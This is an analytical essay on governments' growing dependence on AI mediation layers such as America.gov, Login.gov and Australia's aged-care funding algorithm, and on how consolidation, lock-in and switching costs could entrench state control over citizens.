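# Government dependence on AI mediation layers and the entrenchment of control over citizens

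## What an AI mediation layer is, and what it means to depend on one

An AI mediation layer is an AI system, together with its identity checks and data links, that stands between people and public bodies. Citizens use it to claim a benefit or report a change of address, and officials may use it to get information about citizens and take action concerning them. Governments have used computers for such work for decades, but newer software can handle ordinary language, assess an individual case and make changes in several agencies' records, which makes it practical to put one system in front of many services. Critics fear that such a system can become very hard to do without, and that whoever controls it may gain lasting power over the people who need it. Supporters point to long queues, large backlogs and forms that many claimants cannot complete without help.

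### One claim, five functions

A hypothetical woman in the United States receives a disability benefit and has to show that she is still disabled. The Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays these benefits, calls this a continuing disability review. The Social Security Administration (2025) told Congress it expected to complete 400,000 full medical reviews that year. The agency already has many of the tools used in this example. An AI mediation layer can do five things with her case: identify her, interpret her request, decide or recommend, carry out the decision, and record it.

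The agency first has to know who she is. An ordinary web portal checks this with a password and a code. AI adds least at this step, mainly by matching faces or linking records that do not quite agree, but every later step depends on this one. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 attorneys and benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. Their paper describes how the agency began to require anyone who wanted payments to go to a different bank account to either identify themselves online or visit an office.

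Next, she makes her request. In a portal, she has to know which menu option fits. A language model lets her say in her own words that her condition has got worse and that a letter has confused her, which helps if she does not know the name of the form. But when the agency replaced its telephone menus with an AI assistant in 2025, advocates told Savin and colleagues that it often misunderstood callers. One attorney said that a caller without "the right words" could not get through to a person at all. The Social Security Administration gives a much more positive account in *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements*, which says that technology handles 30 percent of all calls instantly. Both accounts can be true, because a call can end quickly without solving the caller's problem.

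Then someone has to judge whether she is still disabled. A portal can apply a fixed rule, such as an earnings limit, but it can do little with a psychiatrist's notes. AI can bring something like judgement to individual cases. The Social Security Administration (2024) listed in an inventory of its AI uses a machine-learning model that flags cases for review, and another that picks out new applications likely to succeed so that staff can take them first. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes a tool that searches clinical text for passages relevant to a disability decision. These tools advise human adjudicators, who make the decisions. But an adjudicator with a long file and little time may read only the passages the software has found, so the software's selection can influence the decision.

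Carrying out the decision means changing a payment, sending a letter and perhaps telling other agencies. With a portal, clerks do much of this. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions with limited supervision, could do it across several agencies' databases. According to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, Brian Peltier, the agency's chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that such agents were ready for government work, but warned that they can behave unexpectedly and need constant testing. He described the change as coming soon, so it is still largely a prospect at this agency. The data links are further along. An official told Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, that complete medical records can now reach the agency within seconds or minutes.

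The last function is keeping the record. If the woman loses and appeals, an online tracker from the Social Security Administration (2026) will show her how far the appeal has got. The record also determines what the next official can do for her. When the new telephone system sent callers to whichever field office was less busy, Savin and colleagues report, staff there could see only part of a file from another office and often could not help. The agency has since introduced a technical fix, though some advocates say that problems persist. Automated records can be incomplete in more harmful ways. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely.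 An official of the same department said that trained employees decide every disability claim, which may well be true, but this would not help a veteran much if the employee worked from a bad summary.

Software can reduce the staff time each case takes, which affects all five functions. Reviewers' time currently limits how many people the agency can re-examine in a year. If software did most of the reviewing, the agency could in principle review every beneficiary every year, or every month, and how often to do so would become a political choice. Automated review could catch errors early and spare people long waits, but it could equally keep people in permanent doubt about their income.

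### What kind of go-between this is

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes an intermediary as something that conveys communication or action between two parties. Some intermediaries, such as telephone lines and postal services, are passive conduits. Algorithmic intermediaries, he argues, monitor the relations they carry and intervene in them in real time, so they partly make those relations what they are. His examples are mostly commercial platforms, but he also includes software that monitors warehouse workers and face recognition on street cameras.

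Clerks at a counter also shape the encounter, but a thousand clerks will apply a new instruction unevenly, and some will question it. A change to a layer's configuration (its rules, prompts, thresholds, data links and permissions, along with the authority to change them) can alter every encounter on the same afternoon.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, compare intermediaries along three scales: whether they represent one party or go between both, whose interests they advance, and how far they determine what is possible in the relationship. They worry about AI agents that belong to large companies while appearing to work for the user. A government layer raises a similar worry. The disability claimant may experience it as a helper that explains her options, but the agency that will decide her claim configures it, an arrangement that would give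 a lawyer a conflict of interest.

Engineers and scholars of public administration tend to describe government's digital systems as a stack. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels. From the bottom up, they are shared digital infrastructure such as identity systems, the collection and analysis of data for policy, algorithmic processes that support or make decisions, and the services that citizens see. The paper also separates government *through* algorithms, where people use software for bounded tasks, from government *by* algorithms, where software takes over much of the deciding, and government *with* algorithms, where people and software work as partners. It argues that governments fail when they build the four levels in isolation, and that weak foundations hold back everything above. That seems right as engineering advice.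 But the more closely the levels fit together, the harder it is to take one out and the more services a single change at the bottom can affect, a consequence the paper gives less weight.

### Three tests of dependence

Heavy use of a system is not yet dependence. Most people who bank online could still find a branch if they had to. Three tests help to tell the difference:

- Can a person get the service without the layer? This requires a fallback channel, such as a counter, a telephone line with a person on it or a paper form.
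- Could the agency still do the work if the layer stopped?
- Can anyone outside the agency and its supplier check what the layer did?

The American disability review is a mild case. It does fairly well on the first test because the Social Security Administration's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement for Form SSA-454-BK* describes three ways for beneficiaries to complete the review report, including a paper form and an interview at a field office. In practice, field offices are harder to use than the rule suggests. One specialist told Savin and colleagues that appointments were a month or two away, and others described offices that turned away people who didn't have an appointment.

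The second test is more worrying. Human adjudicators still know how to do reviews, but the agency has been losing staff quickly. By August 2026 nearly 8,000 more employees had left than had joined since January 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*. First-time claims awaiting a decision rose from 853,000 in a late-June update to 911,000 at the end of September. But the backlog was still well below its 2024 peak, and first decisions were coming 24 days faster than a year earlier. The Social Security Administration (2026) also announced in March that it would move medical reviews from state offices to a single federal operation. State offices will still handle new claims, and the agency expects the move to improve accountability and speed up decisions on those claims. The move also leaves fewer places where people practise doing reviews.

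An agency can therefore go from passing this test to failing it without changing its software if it doesn't replace departing staff who could do the job by hand. An attorney in the interviews thought a new employee needs about three years to become fully trained. *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, from the National Academy of Social Insurance, a research organisation, says the agency should not cut staff on the assumption that AI will fill the gap before safeguards are in place.

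The agency partly meets the third test. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* ("super intelligence" is the agency's current phrase for AI) links to its strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory of uses. The inventory shows outsiders which tools exist, but not what a tool did with a particular claimant's file.

Australia's aged care system is a severe case of this dependence. Under the Support at Home programme, which began in 2025, an assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year. An error of one level can cost between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Against expert advice, the government removed the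 assessors' power to override the result, in order to treat thousands of applicants consistently. This is a serious reason, since two assessors might well rate the same person differently. But the change leaves applicants with no ordinary route to funding except through the algorithm. By April 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review.

Outsiders cannot check the results either. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, citing The Guardian, reports that Ian Anderson, the federal ombudsman, found no meaningful public explanation of how the algorithm turns answers into an outcome. He doubted that a new procedure for assessors to refer errors to the health department would be enough.

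The second test gives an odd result here. The government built the algorithm from scores that experts supplied, so people can make these judgements, but the law stops assessors from making them. The technology is a simple scoring formula with no conversation and no agents, and some readers would hesitate to call it AI. Severe dependence seems to come more from the rules around a tool than from how advanced the tool is.

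A dispute over Australia's separate disability insurance scheme raises the same issue. *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*, in Dubbo Photo News, cites a Guardian report of an internal briefing suggesting that staff would be unable to amend computer-generated support plans, and the agency's statement that trained staff would always approve them. Both could be true, because staff could approve a plan without being able to change it. As of September 2026, nobody had validated the algorithm that the government plans to use, according to Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026).

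### Who depends, and who holds the power

"Dependence" covers several relationships, and one can exist without the others. An agency may depend on its supplier because only the supplier can repair, alter or explain the system. The state may depend on the layer because it no longer has the staff or the files to work without it. A citizen may depend on the layer because her income passes through it. If a government writes all its own software, it no longer depends on suppliers for it, but its citizens depend on the layer as much as before. A citizen with a good paper alternative is fairly safe even if her agency depends entirely on a contractor.

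Dependence can also give power to different parties. The governing body may gain it, meaning whoever holds public authority over the citizens concerned, whether a national executive, a ruling party or a city government. In the Australian case, for example, the government decided that assessors should lose the override. The supplier may gain power instead if officials cannot change the configuration without its help.

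Control may also pass to no identifiable person. Advocates told Savin and colleagues that when the Social Security Administration cut its ten regional offices to four, they lost the people they used to contact about errors that a local office would not fix. Such errors can persist even if nobody wanted them. This is bad for claimants, and a layer that nobody controls could frustrate a president just as much. But this loss of control differs from entrenchment, in which a governing body becomes much harder to remove, replace or constrain than before.

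### Reach, escape and the cost of changing

Three older ideas help to connect dependence with political power. In a 1984 essay, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that people confuse when they call a state strong. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. An ancient emperor might be able to order any subject's death but have no way of knowing what a distant villager earned. A modern democracy can deduct income tax from wages before workers receive them, but only under a law that a legislature has passed.

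An AI mediation layer adds to infrastructural power almost by definition, and much of that addition is welcome, because a state has to find its disabled citizens before it can pay them. The central dispute is whether the layer also adds to despotic power. Courts, legislatures and elections remain in place when an agency installs software. The argument for concern is that a ruler also has to negotiate inside the state whenever an order needs the cooperation of thousands of officials, and that a layer can reduce how many of them the ruler needs.

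In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that serves people badly (*exit*) and complaining or protesting within it (*voice*). Exit can weaken voice, depending on who leaves. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railways, whose dissatisfied customers moved their goods to lorries. The railways lost the people most likely to complain, and service stayed poor because public money covered the financial losses.

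A benefit claimant cannot take her claim to another state unless she emigrates. In Hirschman's terms, her exit is a fallback channel, and her voice is an appeal, a complaint, a vote or a protest. Something like his railway problem already exists on the American telephone line. Attorneys learned within weeks which word to repeat until the AI assistant passed them to a person, and some then called the system manageable. A claimant without an attorney may never learn the word, and the attorneys, who are best placed to complain, have less reason to.

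The third idea is *lock-in*, a state in which the burden of changing to another arrangement, even a better one, outweighs the benefit to those who could decide to change. It matters who decides, because an agency may give little weight to the afternoons a claimant loses. Economists model lock-in using switching costs, which include everything that must be spent or given up to replace one system with another, from contract fees to staff habits.

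### The argument as a chain

The case for concern has a close relative in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who argue that states serve their populations partly because they need them. They need taxpayers and soldiers, and they need officials who can question an order or quietly fail to carry it out. If AI supplies the work instead, that source of restraint weakens even where elections continue. This is a theoretical argument about a future in which AI replaces human labour very widely. The argument about mediation layers is narrower and could apply sooner, but it needs six things to happen:

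1. **Consolidation.** Many services come to pass through one layer. This fails if agencies keep separate systems and working fallback channels.
2. **Lock-in.** The government finds the layer too costly to replace. This fails if it can swap suppliers or components cheaply, or if a scandal makes the old system costlier to keep than to drop.
3. **Loss of officials' discretion.** Staff lose the room to judge a case, delay an order or refuse it. This fails where the law leaves them the last word and managers leave them time to use it.
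4. **Conditional access and policing.** The governing body makes services or rights depend on a status that the layer holds and can change, and police work through shared systems as well. This fails if courts forbid such uses, or if the governing body never attempts them.
5. **Weaker resistance.** People protest, organise or evade less because they have more to lose. This fails if they find ways around the layer, or if cutting people off makes more opponents than it silences.
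6. **Durability.** The resulting control lasts. This fails if the governing body loses an election or splits, in which case the layer may survive and pass to its rivals.

Each link can fail separately, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next. The links also need not occur in order. Australia's home-care algorithm took away assessors' discretion within a single programme, without any consolidation across government, and resistance did not weaken. Families appealed, one of the tool's designers attacked how the government had used it, and the ombudsman, himself a federal official, called the system unfair in a report.

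## How public services come to pass through one layer

Consolidation is the first link in that chain, and governments seldom do it all at once. They build towards it in steps, most of which look like ordinary improvements to a website. The order varies and some countries skip a step, but it usually runs like this:

1. Many agencies accept one shared sign-on.
2. Agencies link their data, so that details a person gave to one can fill in a form for another.
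3. An AI front end answers questions about all their services in one place.
4. The front end starts to carry out transactions, so that it renews a passport instead of explaining how to.
5. The layer becomes the default. Agencies send people to it first and plan their staffing around it.
6. Agencies close the other channels.

Most of this can happen without AI. India's Aadhaar identity number reached more than a billion people before chatbots were useful, and since 2014 Denmark has required residents aged 15 and over to receive official post digitally unless they obtain an exemption. AI matters most for the front end and transactions, because it lets one system handle requests that used to need many separate forms and people who understood them.

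Using the layer is officially optional until the other channels close, but it often becomes necessary earlier, once the layer is the default and the counter has too few staff. Suppose the disability claimant from the earlier example wants her payments to go to a different bank account. She may sign in or visit an office. If the office can't see her for two months and her rent is due in three weeks, she will sign in. Someone who lives near a quiet office keeps the choice for longer, so the change happens at different times for different people. People who lack the right documents or a phone can't use the layer at all, and if they also lose practical access to an office, they are worse off than before the layer was built.

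Agencies lose their choice sooner than citizens do. In the United States this is happening now, at the sign-on.

### The American sign-on mandate

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and shared services, launched the sign-in service Login.gov in 2017. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026) calls it "one account for government" and reports that more than 50 federal and state agencies use it. Until recently, agencies could choose a commercial competitor instead, and many did.

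On 31 August 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, issued memorandum M-26-18. The memorandum, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* by OMB director Vought (2026), sets different rules for authentication and identity verification. *Authentication* confirms that the person signing in is the one who opened the account, usually with a password and a code. Agencies must offer Login.gov for this on every public website where individuals sign in for themselves. *Identity verification* confirms that the person is who she claims to be. Agencies must use Login.gov for this unless they determine that it doesn't suit a particular service's users, risks or operations.

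The duty to offer Login.gov already stood in federal law. The memorandum adds a timetable:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Agencies report every public website that has a sign-in |
| 28 April 2027 | Agencies assess the identity risks of each service and choose how strict its checks should be |
| 31 August 2027 | Agencies put Login.gov on existing websites for "high impact" services, the ones that deal with the public most |
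| End of February 2028 | Agencies report how many people use Login.gov and its rivals on those websites |
| 31 August 2028 | Agencies put Login.gov on all other existing websites that the policy covers |

An agency that can't meet one of the two deployment deadlines has to explain why, and its head must personally certify the explanation to OMB and to committees of Congress. In *One front door*, a FedScoop opinion piece, a former security chief at a federal agency expects this requirement to make the mandate succeed where earlier technology mandates lapsed unnoticed, because a cabinet secretary's letter to Congress would draw attention.

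Agencies may keep other sign-on options if Login.gov can't fully meet a need, as with young people or Americans abroad who have few official records, or if removing an existing option would burden many people who rely on it. Social Security, for example, also accepts ID.me, a commercial service with many users, and could probably keep it for some time under the second condition. But agencies must phase out any option that meets neither condition, keep reviewing those that remain, and promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts. The second condition may weaken by itself, because an option's user base shrinks if new users go elsewhere.

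In 2019, OMB told agencies to use shared identity services where they existed, whether the government or a company provided them. M-26-18 replaces that rule with a preference for one provider. Biometric Update's *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* compares the final text with a draft from a week earlier and finds the final version stricter about competitors. It describes the result as a presumption in favour of consolidation, which seems fair.

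The mandate excludes websites that serve only organisations, or only people acting for somebody else, such as a claimant's attorney. It also exempts the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. The memorandum does not close any telephone line or office, but it describes telephone, in-person and paper dealings as "more costly and often less secure", and it counts people's resort to them among the harms of bad websites. That description may be true on average, but the older channels also gave people another route when the online system failed them. According to the FedScoop piece, people who failed an online identity check "picked up the phone or drove to a field office".

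The memorandum also begins to link data. Agencies should use information from Login.gov to fill in a user's forms if she consents and the law allows it. GSA must report on digital credentials that could prove a fact about someone, such as that she is a veteran. Both measures would spare people from giving the same answers repeatedly.

Vid Desai, a former chief information officer of the Food and Drug Administration, supports a single system for authentication but wants separate agencies to keep control of *authorisation*, the decision about what a person may do or receive, according to Federal News Network. Under that design, whoever runs a shared sign-on such as Login.gov cannot award or refuse a pension. They could still lock someone out of an account, which becomes more serious with each service that the account opens. The division therefore protects people best when they have another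 way to reach those services.

### What America.gov does, and what it is meant to do

On 29 September 2026, four weeks after the sign-on memorandum, President Donald Trump launched America.gov and signed Executive Order 14432, which makes the site the government's main online entrance. The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built the site. GSA runs it, so the same agency now operates both the sign-on and the front end.

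At launch, America.gov was a chatbot for public information. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) describes a chat box that accepts typed or spoken questions and attachments, and returns an AI-generated answer with links to official pages. It can explain how to replace a Social Security card or compare plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people. It does not give tax, legal or investment advice, and users do not need an account. Of the steps above, the site reached the AI front end before the shared sign-on was complete.

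The site does not prominently identify the models it uses. According to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, Google confirmed that the site uses its Gemini model, and Joe Gebbia, who heads the National Design Studio, said it also uses Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI had not announced any involvement at the time.

The executive order covers much more than the chatbot. It applies to "covered services", which ExecutiveGov (2026) defines as public-facing services that are available online and reach more than 100,000 users in any 12-month period. Agencies must connect these services to America.gov and finish integrating Login.gov, which will check users' identities. Tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service is exempt, as are services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. But OMB may add or remove covered services simply by issuing a memorandum,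 according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

Sources disagree on when transactions will start. ExecutiveGov expects Medicare enrolment and passport renewal on the site later in 2026, while Engadget puts Medicare enrolment and passport applications in 2027. The site's own page of coming features, quoted by Scribner, promises the ability "to complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027. All three could be roughly right if one or two services appear in late 2026 and the rest follow. The site's own date seems the safest to rely on. OMB's instructions to agencies are not due until 28 December 2026, and they had not been issued when Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) went through the order on 2 October. Agencies might connect a few services before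 they have those instructions, but it would be surprising if they connected many.

The present site and the planned one differ most on privacy. At the launch Gebbia said that users need not log in and that the platform does not track them, and the site's privacy policy promises not to keep their messages. These promises suit a chatbot that explains how Medicare works, but they can't fully apply to one that enrols a named person in it. Engadget observes that the site does not explain how it will reconcile the two. Bureaucracy Times, a blog that covers the government's daily register of official documents, found the likely answer in the order, which describes a place where "an individual may sign in". People would be able to ask questions anonymously but would have to identify themselves to get anything done.

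The order also promises that the portal will not gather people's records into one central federal system, and that agencies will keep custody of their own files. Bureaucracy Times accepts this but argues, in what it labels an inference, that the order still requires an identity system, which is different from a records system. One credential would open records at many agencies, and the order does not address what traces the credential leaves.

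The point seems right and fairly important. Someone who could see only that a woman signed in to a disability service on Monday and a veterans' service on Tuesday would learn a good deal about her without opening a file. The statement about records doesn't settle whether anyone can see this. That depends on technical choices that OMB and GSA have yet to explain, and they may choose well. A sign-on service can be built to keep few logs and delete them soon.

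The order keeps in-person, telephone, postal and agency-specific channels. The National Law Review article therefore calls America.gov an additional option, which is legally correct. But the government could keep the other channels open without paying for enough people to run them.

### An afternoon's change of configuration

America.gov has already shown, on a small scale, how quickly a layer's behaviour can change. Before the launch event, the site used official sources to answer questions about the 2020 presidential election, and its answers contradicted Trump's claims that he lost because of fraud. Associated Press' *Trump touts 'America.gov'* (2026) reports that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking. When asked again about the election, the site replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached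 or convicted of felonies.

The change may have been innocent. Official websites usually avoid party politics, and this one carries a disclaimer that it offers no campaign or party information. A team that saw embarrassing exchanges on launch day might well have widened a filter in a hurry. But an impeachment is a matter of public record, so the filter blocked facts along with opinions. Nobody has established who made the change or why. The episode shows that someone could change the answers every visitor received within hours and without public notice. That does little harm on a site that only answers questions, since the same facts are easy to find elsewhere, but it would matter more on a site that handled people's claims.

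### Britain and Abu Dhabi

Britain has moved more slowly. The Government Digital Service, which runs the central GOV.UK website, first tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, with invited users. Nearly 70 percent of them found its answers useful, according to results published in January 2024, but the service judged the answers not yet accurate enough for a site people rely on for facts. A wider trial with business users followed later that year. GOV.UK Chat became available to the general public in May 2026, but only in the government's mobile app.

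Britain and the United States now both have an AI front end that answers questions, after quite different amounts of testing. GOV.UK Chat is further from being a default because it is only available in an app, and people can still use the ordinary website. Britain could later join it to GOV.UK One Login, its shared sign-on. The American order differs mainly in committing agencies in advance to the later steps.

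In Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, the TAMM app already brings together services from across the emirate's government, including transactions. In January 2025 the government published a strategy, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about 3.5 billion dollars), to become what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027 and to automate all of its processes. In October 2025 it presented TAMM AutoGov, a feature that handles recurring tasks, such as renewing a licence or paying a bill, without the user having to ask each time.

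These are a government's announcements about itself, and the 2027 target may slip or turn out to mean something modest. But AutoGov suggests what could come after transactions. Authorising a system to renew things is convenient, but a person who does so may eventually not know how renewal works. Users of a similar app in Britain would have more ways to object, since Abu Dhabi's residents cannot vote out their ruler and most are foreigners whose right to stay depends on a permit from the same state.

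None of the sources cited here on America.gov, GOV.UK Chat or TAMM shows a government using such a portal for political control, by withholding services from opponents, watching critics or rewarding supporters. For America.gov, this is weak evidence of safety. The site is about a week old, it handles no transactions, and people use it without an account, so there is almost nothing to withhold and little to watch. A lack of reported abuse will be stronger evidence once people sign in and depend on the site.

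### The case for one point of access

The benefits on offer are large, and they go disproportionately to people who cope badly with the present arrangement.

The White House estimates that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, according to ExecutiveGov, or around 30 hours per resident. Much of that time goes to giving the government information it already has. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the sign-on policy says that dealings across several services are rarely smooth, and Federal News Network quotes its claim that nearly two-thirds of surveyed Americans called repeated requests for the same information a hassle. The 10 billion hours overstate what America.gov could save, because tax forms have long made up more than half of the federal paperwork total and the executive order exempts tax filing. Saving even a small part of the remaining time would still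 be worthwhile, especially for a claimant who is ill.

Many people never claim benefits they qualify for. The Internal Revenue Service has long estimated that about one in five eligible workers misses out on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people on low wages. Some don't know it exists and some give up on the forms. There is good evidence that help makes people more likely to enroll. *Take-Up and Targeting*, by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019), reports an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but were not receiving it. Over the following nine months, 6 percent of those the researchers left alone enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who received a letter about their eligibility and 18 percent of those who could also get help with the application by telephone.

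Trained people provided the help in that experiment, and there would never be enough of them to telephone everybody. An AI front end could offer similar help to millions of people at any hour and in many languages. If it did even half as well, it would get a great deal of money to people who are entitled to it. This is probably the strongest argument for such systems, and critics who want to keep the old arrangement have to explain what should happen to the people it misses. Social Security's experience with its telephone assistant is a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

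The patchwork also exposes programmes to fraud. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2023 that unemployment programmes had lost between 100 and 135 billion dollars to fraud during the pandemic. Some of that fraud used stolen identities. A common identity check can give a small agency the same defences as a large one. It can also help reveal when one person is making claims under many names, which is hard to detect within a single programme.

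Duplicated spending is easier to measure. GAO found that between fiscal years 2020 and 2023 the large federal agencies spent about $209 million on commercial identity services and $32.5 million on Login.gov. Yet Login.gov had about 190 million users over those years, and the four commercial services together had about 60 million, so Login.gov cost roughly 17 cents a user and the others $3.50. The comparison probably overstates Login.gov's advantage, since a full identity check costs more than a sign-in and the two groups of users may have needed different services. But some of the spending is wasteful. Vought complains in his memorandum that agencies pay companies to verify facts for which the government holds the official source.

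But a single provider may turn out to be bad. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that the office behind Login.gov had misled agencies for four years about whether the service met federal standards for checking identity. Federal News Network reports that GSA has since fixed the problem, but the episode helps explain why agencies kept paying for alternatives, and those alternatives limited the damage. Eric Mill, who helped launch Login.gov, opposed a mandate ten years ago because he thought a product that nobody can refuse tends to stop improving. He now supports one, and says that the product is far better and that the main obstacle is agencies guarding their territory.

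Each benefit depends on a different step. A shared sign-on is enough to cut duplicated identity costs and much of the identity fraud. Reducing paperwork requires linked data. Reaching people who never claim requires a front end that can interpret what they say and perhaps complete the application for them. Agencies can gain all of these benefits while keeping their counters open, although closing them would also save a significant amount on staffing.

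### More trust, less control

Citizens may notice both the gains in efficiency and the risks when governments use AI. Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat a public body's use of AI as a form of delegation, like hiring an agent. They expected people to worry about whether anyone can understand the system's decisions, whether the government could take the task back, and whether people can challenge the result. To test this, they ran a preregistered survey experiment in which respondents read descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Some descriptions stressed gains in efficiency, and others stressed the risks of delegation.

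Descriptions of efficiency raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Emphasizing the risks sharply lowered both. The researchers call the danger "failure by success," in which a system works well and pleases everyone at first, and the loss of control becomes apparent only after the government has come to rely on it.

The experiment measured reactions to short written scenarios, and people who have used a real portal for a year may feel differently. It also measured perceived control, which can differ from actual control. Somebody who used to wait three months for a letter may have had very little power over the agency, however much control she felt she had. The results fit the researchers' warning imperfectly, because respondents sensed some loss of control even when the description was favourable, so success did not entirely hide the problem from them.

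The finding is still relevant to how a government judges its own system. M-26-18 asks agencies to track how many people pass the identity check, how many give up and how long it takes, along with fraud, security and privacy. These measures are sensible and better than those agencies have often used. But a portal could improve on all of them while its users became less able to understand a decision, challenge it or go elsewhere.

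## Why a government finds it hard to replace the layer

Economists have two main explanations for why a government might keep Login.gov even if a better sign-on service appeared a few years after agencies adopted it. One is *increasing returns*, which make a system more useful as more people adopt it, so an early lead grows. The other is *switching costs*, which rise as an agency builds its work around a system.

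### How an early lead grows

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model of increasing returns in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter also benefits more from a technology the more people have already adopted it, because a widely used technology has more trained users, more compatible products and fewer undiscovered faults.

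Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets 10 points for choosing the one she naturally prefers, plus 2 points for each earlier user of the one she chooses. Once A leads by more than five users, even someone who prefers B does better with A, so everyone who arrives afterward picks A and its lead keeps growing. One technology will eventually get such a lead, and a few early arrivals can determine which. It may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

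Arthur's model partly fits agencies. Each agency that joins a shared sign-on makes it more attractive to the next, because more of the next agency's users will already have an account. But adopters in the model choose separately, and nobody can move them all together, whereas OMB ordered agencies towards Login.gov with one memorandum and could reverse that order the same way. This makes it easier for agencies to switch systems than for adopters in the model, although somebody would have to pay for every agency to move.

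The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that harmful lock-in is rare. If people know of a better technology that is worth the cost of switching, they said, someone can usually profit by organising the switch. This objection is good where private companies compete but weaker for public bodies, because an official who replaces a bad benefits system can't keep any of the savings, and claimants can't pool their money to buy the agency a new one.

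### What a captive customer pays

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed the economics of switching costs in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). For example, if a rival offers an agency the same service for 30 million a year, and moving would cost the equivalent of 10 million a year, the present supplier can charge almost 40 million a year and the agency would still gain nothing by leaving.

Suppliers know this, so they may bid below cost for the first contract and expect to recover the money later, a pattern Farrell and Klemperer call "bargain-then-ripoff". In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for one dollar. These offers look like the bargain stage, though both companies also had reasons to want the government as a prominent customer. A buyer can lose nothing overall when the early discount is as large as the later overcharge. In government,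 however, the officials who sign the contract benefit from the discount, while their successors usually pay the overcharge.

If a government builds the layer itself, no supplier can overcharge it. The switching cost then allows bad service to continue instead.

### When a change is worth making

An agency that considers only its own budget should change systems if the discounted gain exceeds the switching cost. *Discounting* reduces the value of later money, since money today can earn interest or pay off debt. At a rate of 5 percent a year, 40 million received in one year is worth about 38 million today, and the same sum received in ten years is worth about 25 million.

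Take an illustrative case in which a new system would save an agency 40 million a year for ten years. Adding up the ten discounted amounts gives a gain worth about 309 million:

40/1.05 + 40/1.05² + … + 40/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 309

The table shows how the decision can change. All the figures are invented and in millions.

| Situation | Value of the gain | Cost of changing | Worth it to the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
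| Year one | 309 | 200 | Yes |
| Year five, with ten years of savings still ahead | 309 | 400 | No |
| Year one, with a one-in-three chance that the new system fails and saves nothing | 206 | 200 | Barely |
| Year one, but the person deciding counts only the first four years | 142 | 200 | No |

The new system is as good in year five as in year one, but the old one has become harder to leave. If the cost of switching rises at a steady rate between those years, switching stops being worthwhile after about two and a half years. By year five, the new system would have to save about 52 million a year for the agency to break even.

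The last two rows help explain why agencies may keep a system even when replacing it looks cheap. Large public computer projects often fail, and an agency head who expects to leave in four years has little reason to care about savings that come later.

The agency's calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If the new system would save claimants time worth 20 million a year, the total gain in year five rises to about 463 million, which is more than the 400 million cost. The change would then be worth making for the country, though still not for the agency.

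The example assumes that the agency knows in year one what it would gain. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people seldom know this so early. While a technology is new, they can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive, a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. In the example, leaving costs the agency 200 million before it has seen any complaints, audits or court cases, and 400 million afterwards. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct or reverse, since they will often fail to predict the harm.

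### What makes the cost grow

A layer becomes harder to replace partly because it accumulates data. After five years a layer holds case notes, logs and settings, perhaps in a format that only its supplier uses. A new system must read them well enough for an official to explain a three-year-old decision to a claimant who appeals. The layer also links to other agencies' databases, and replacing it means new tests for each link and sometimes a new legal agreement.

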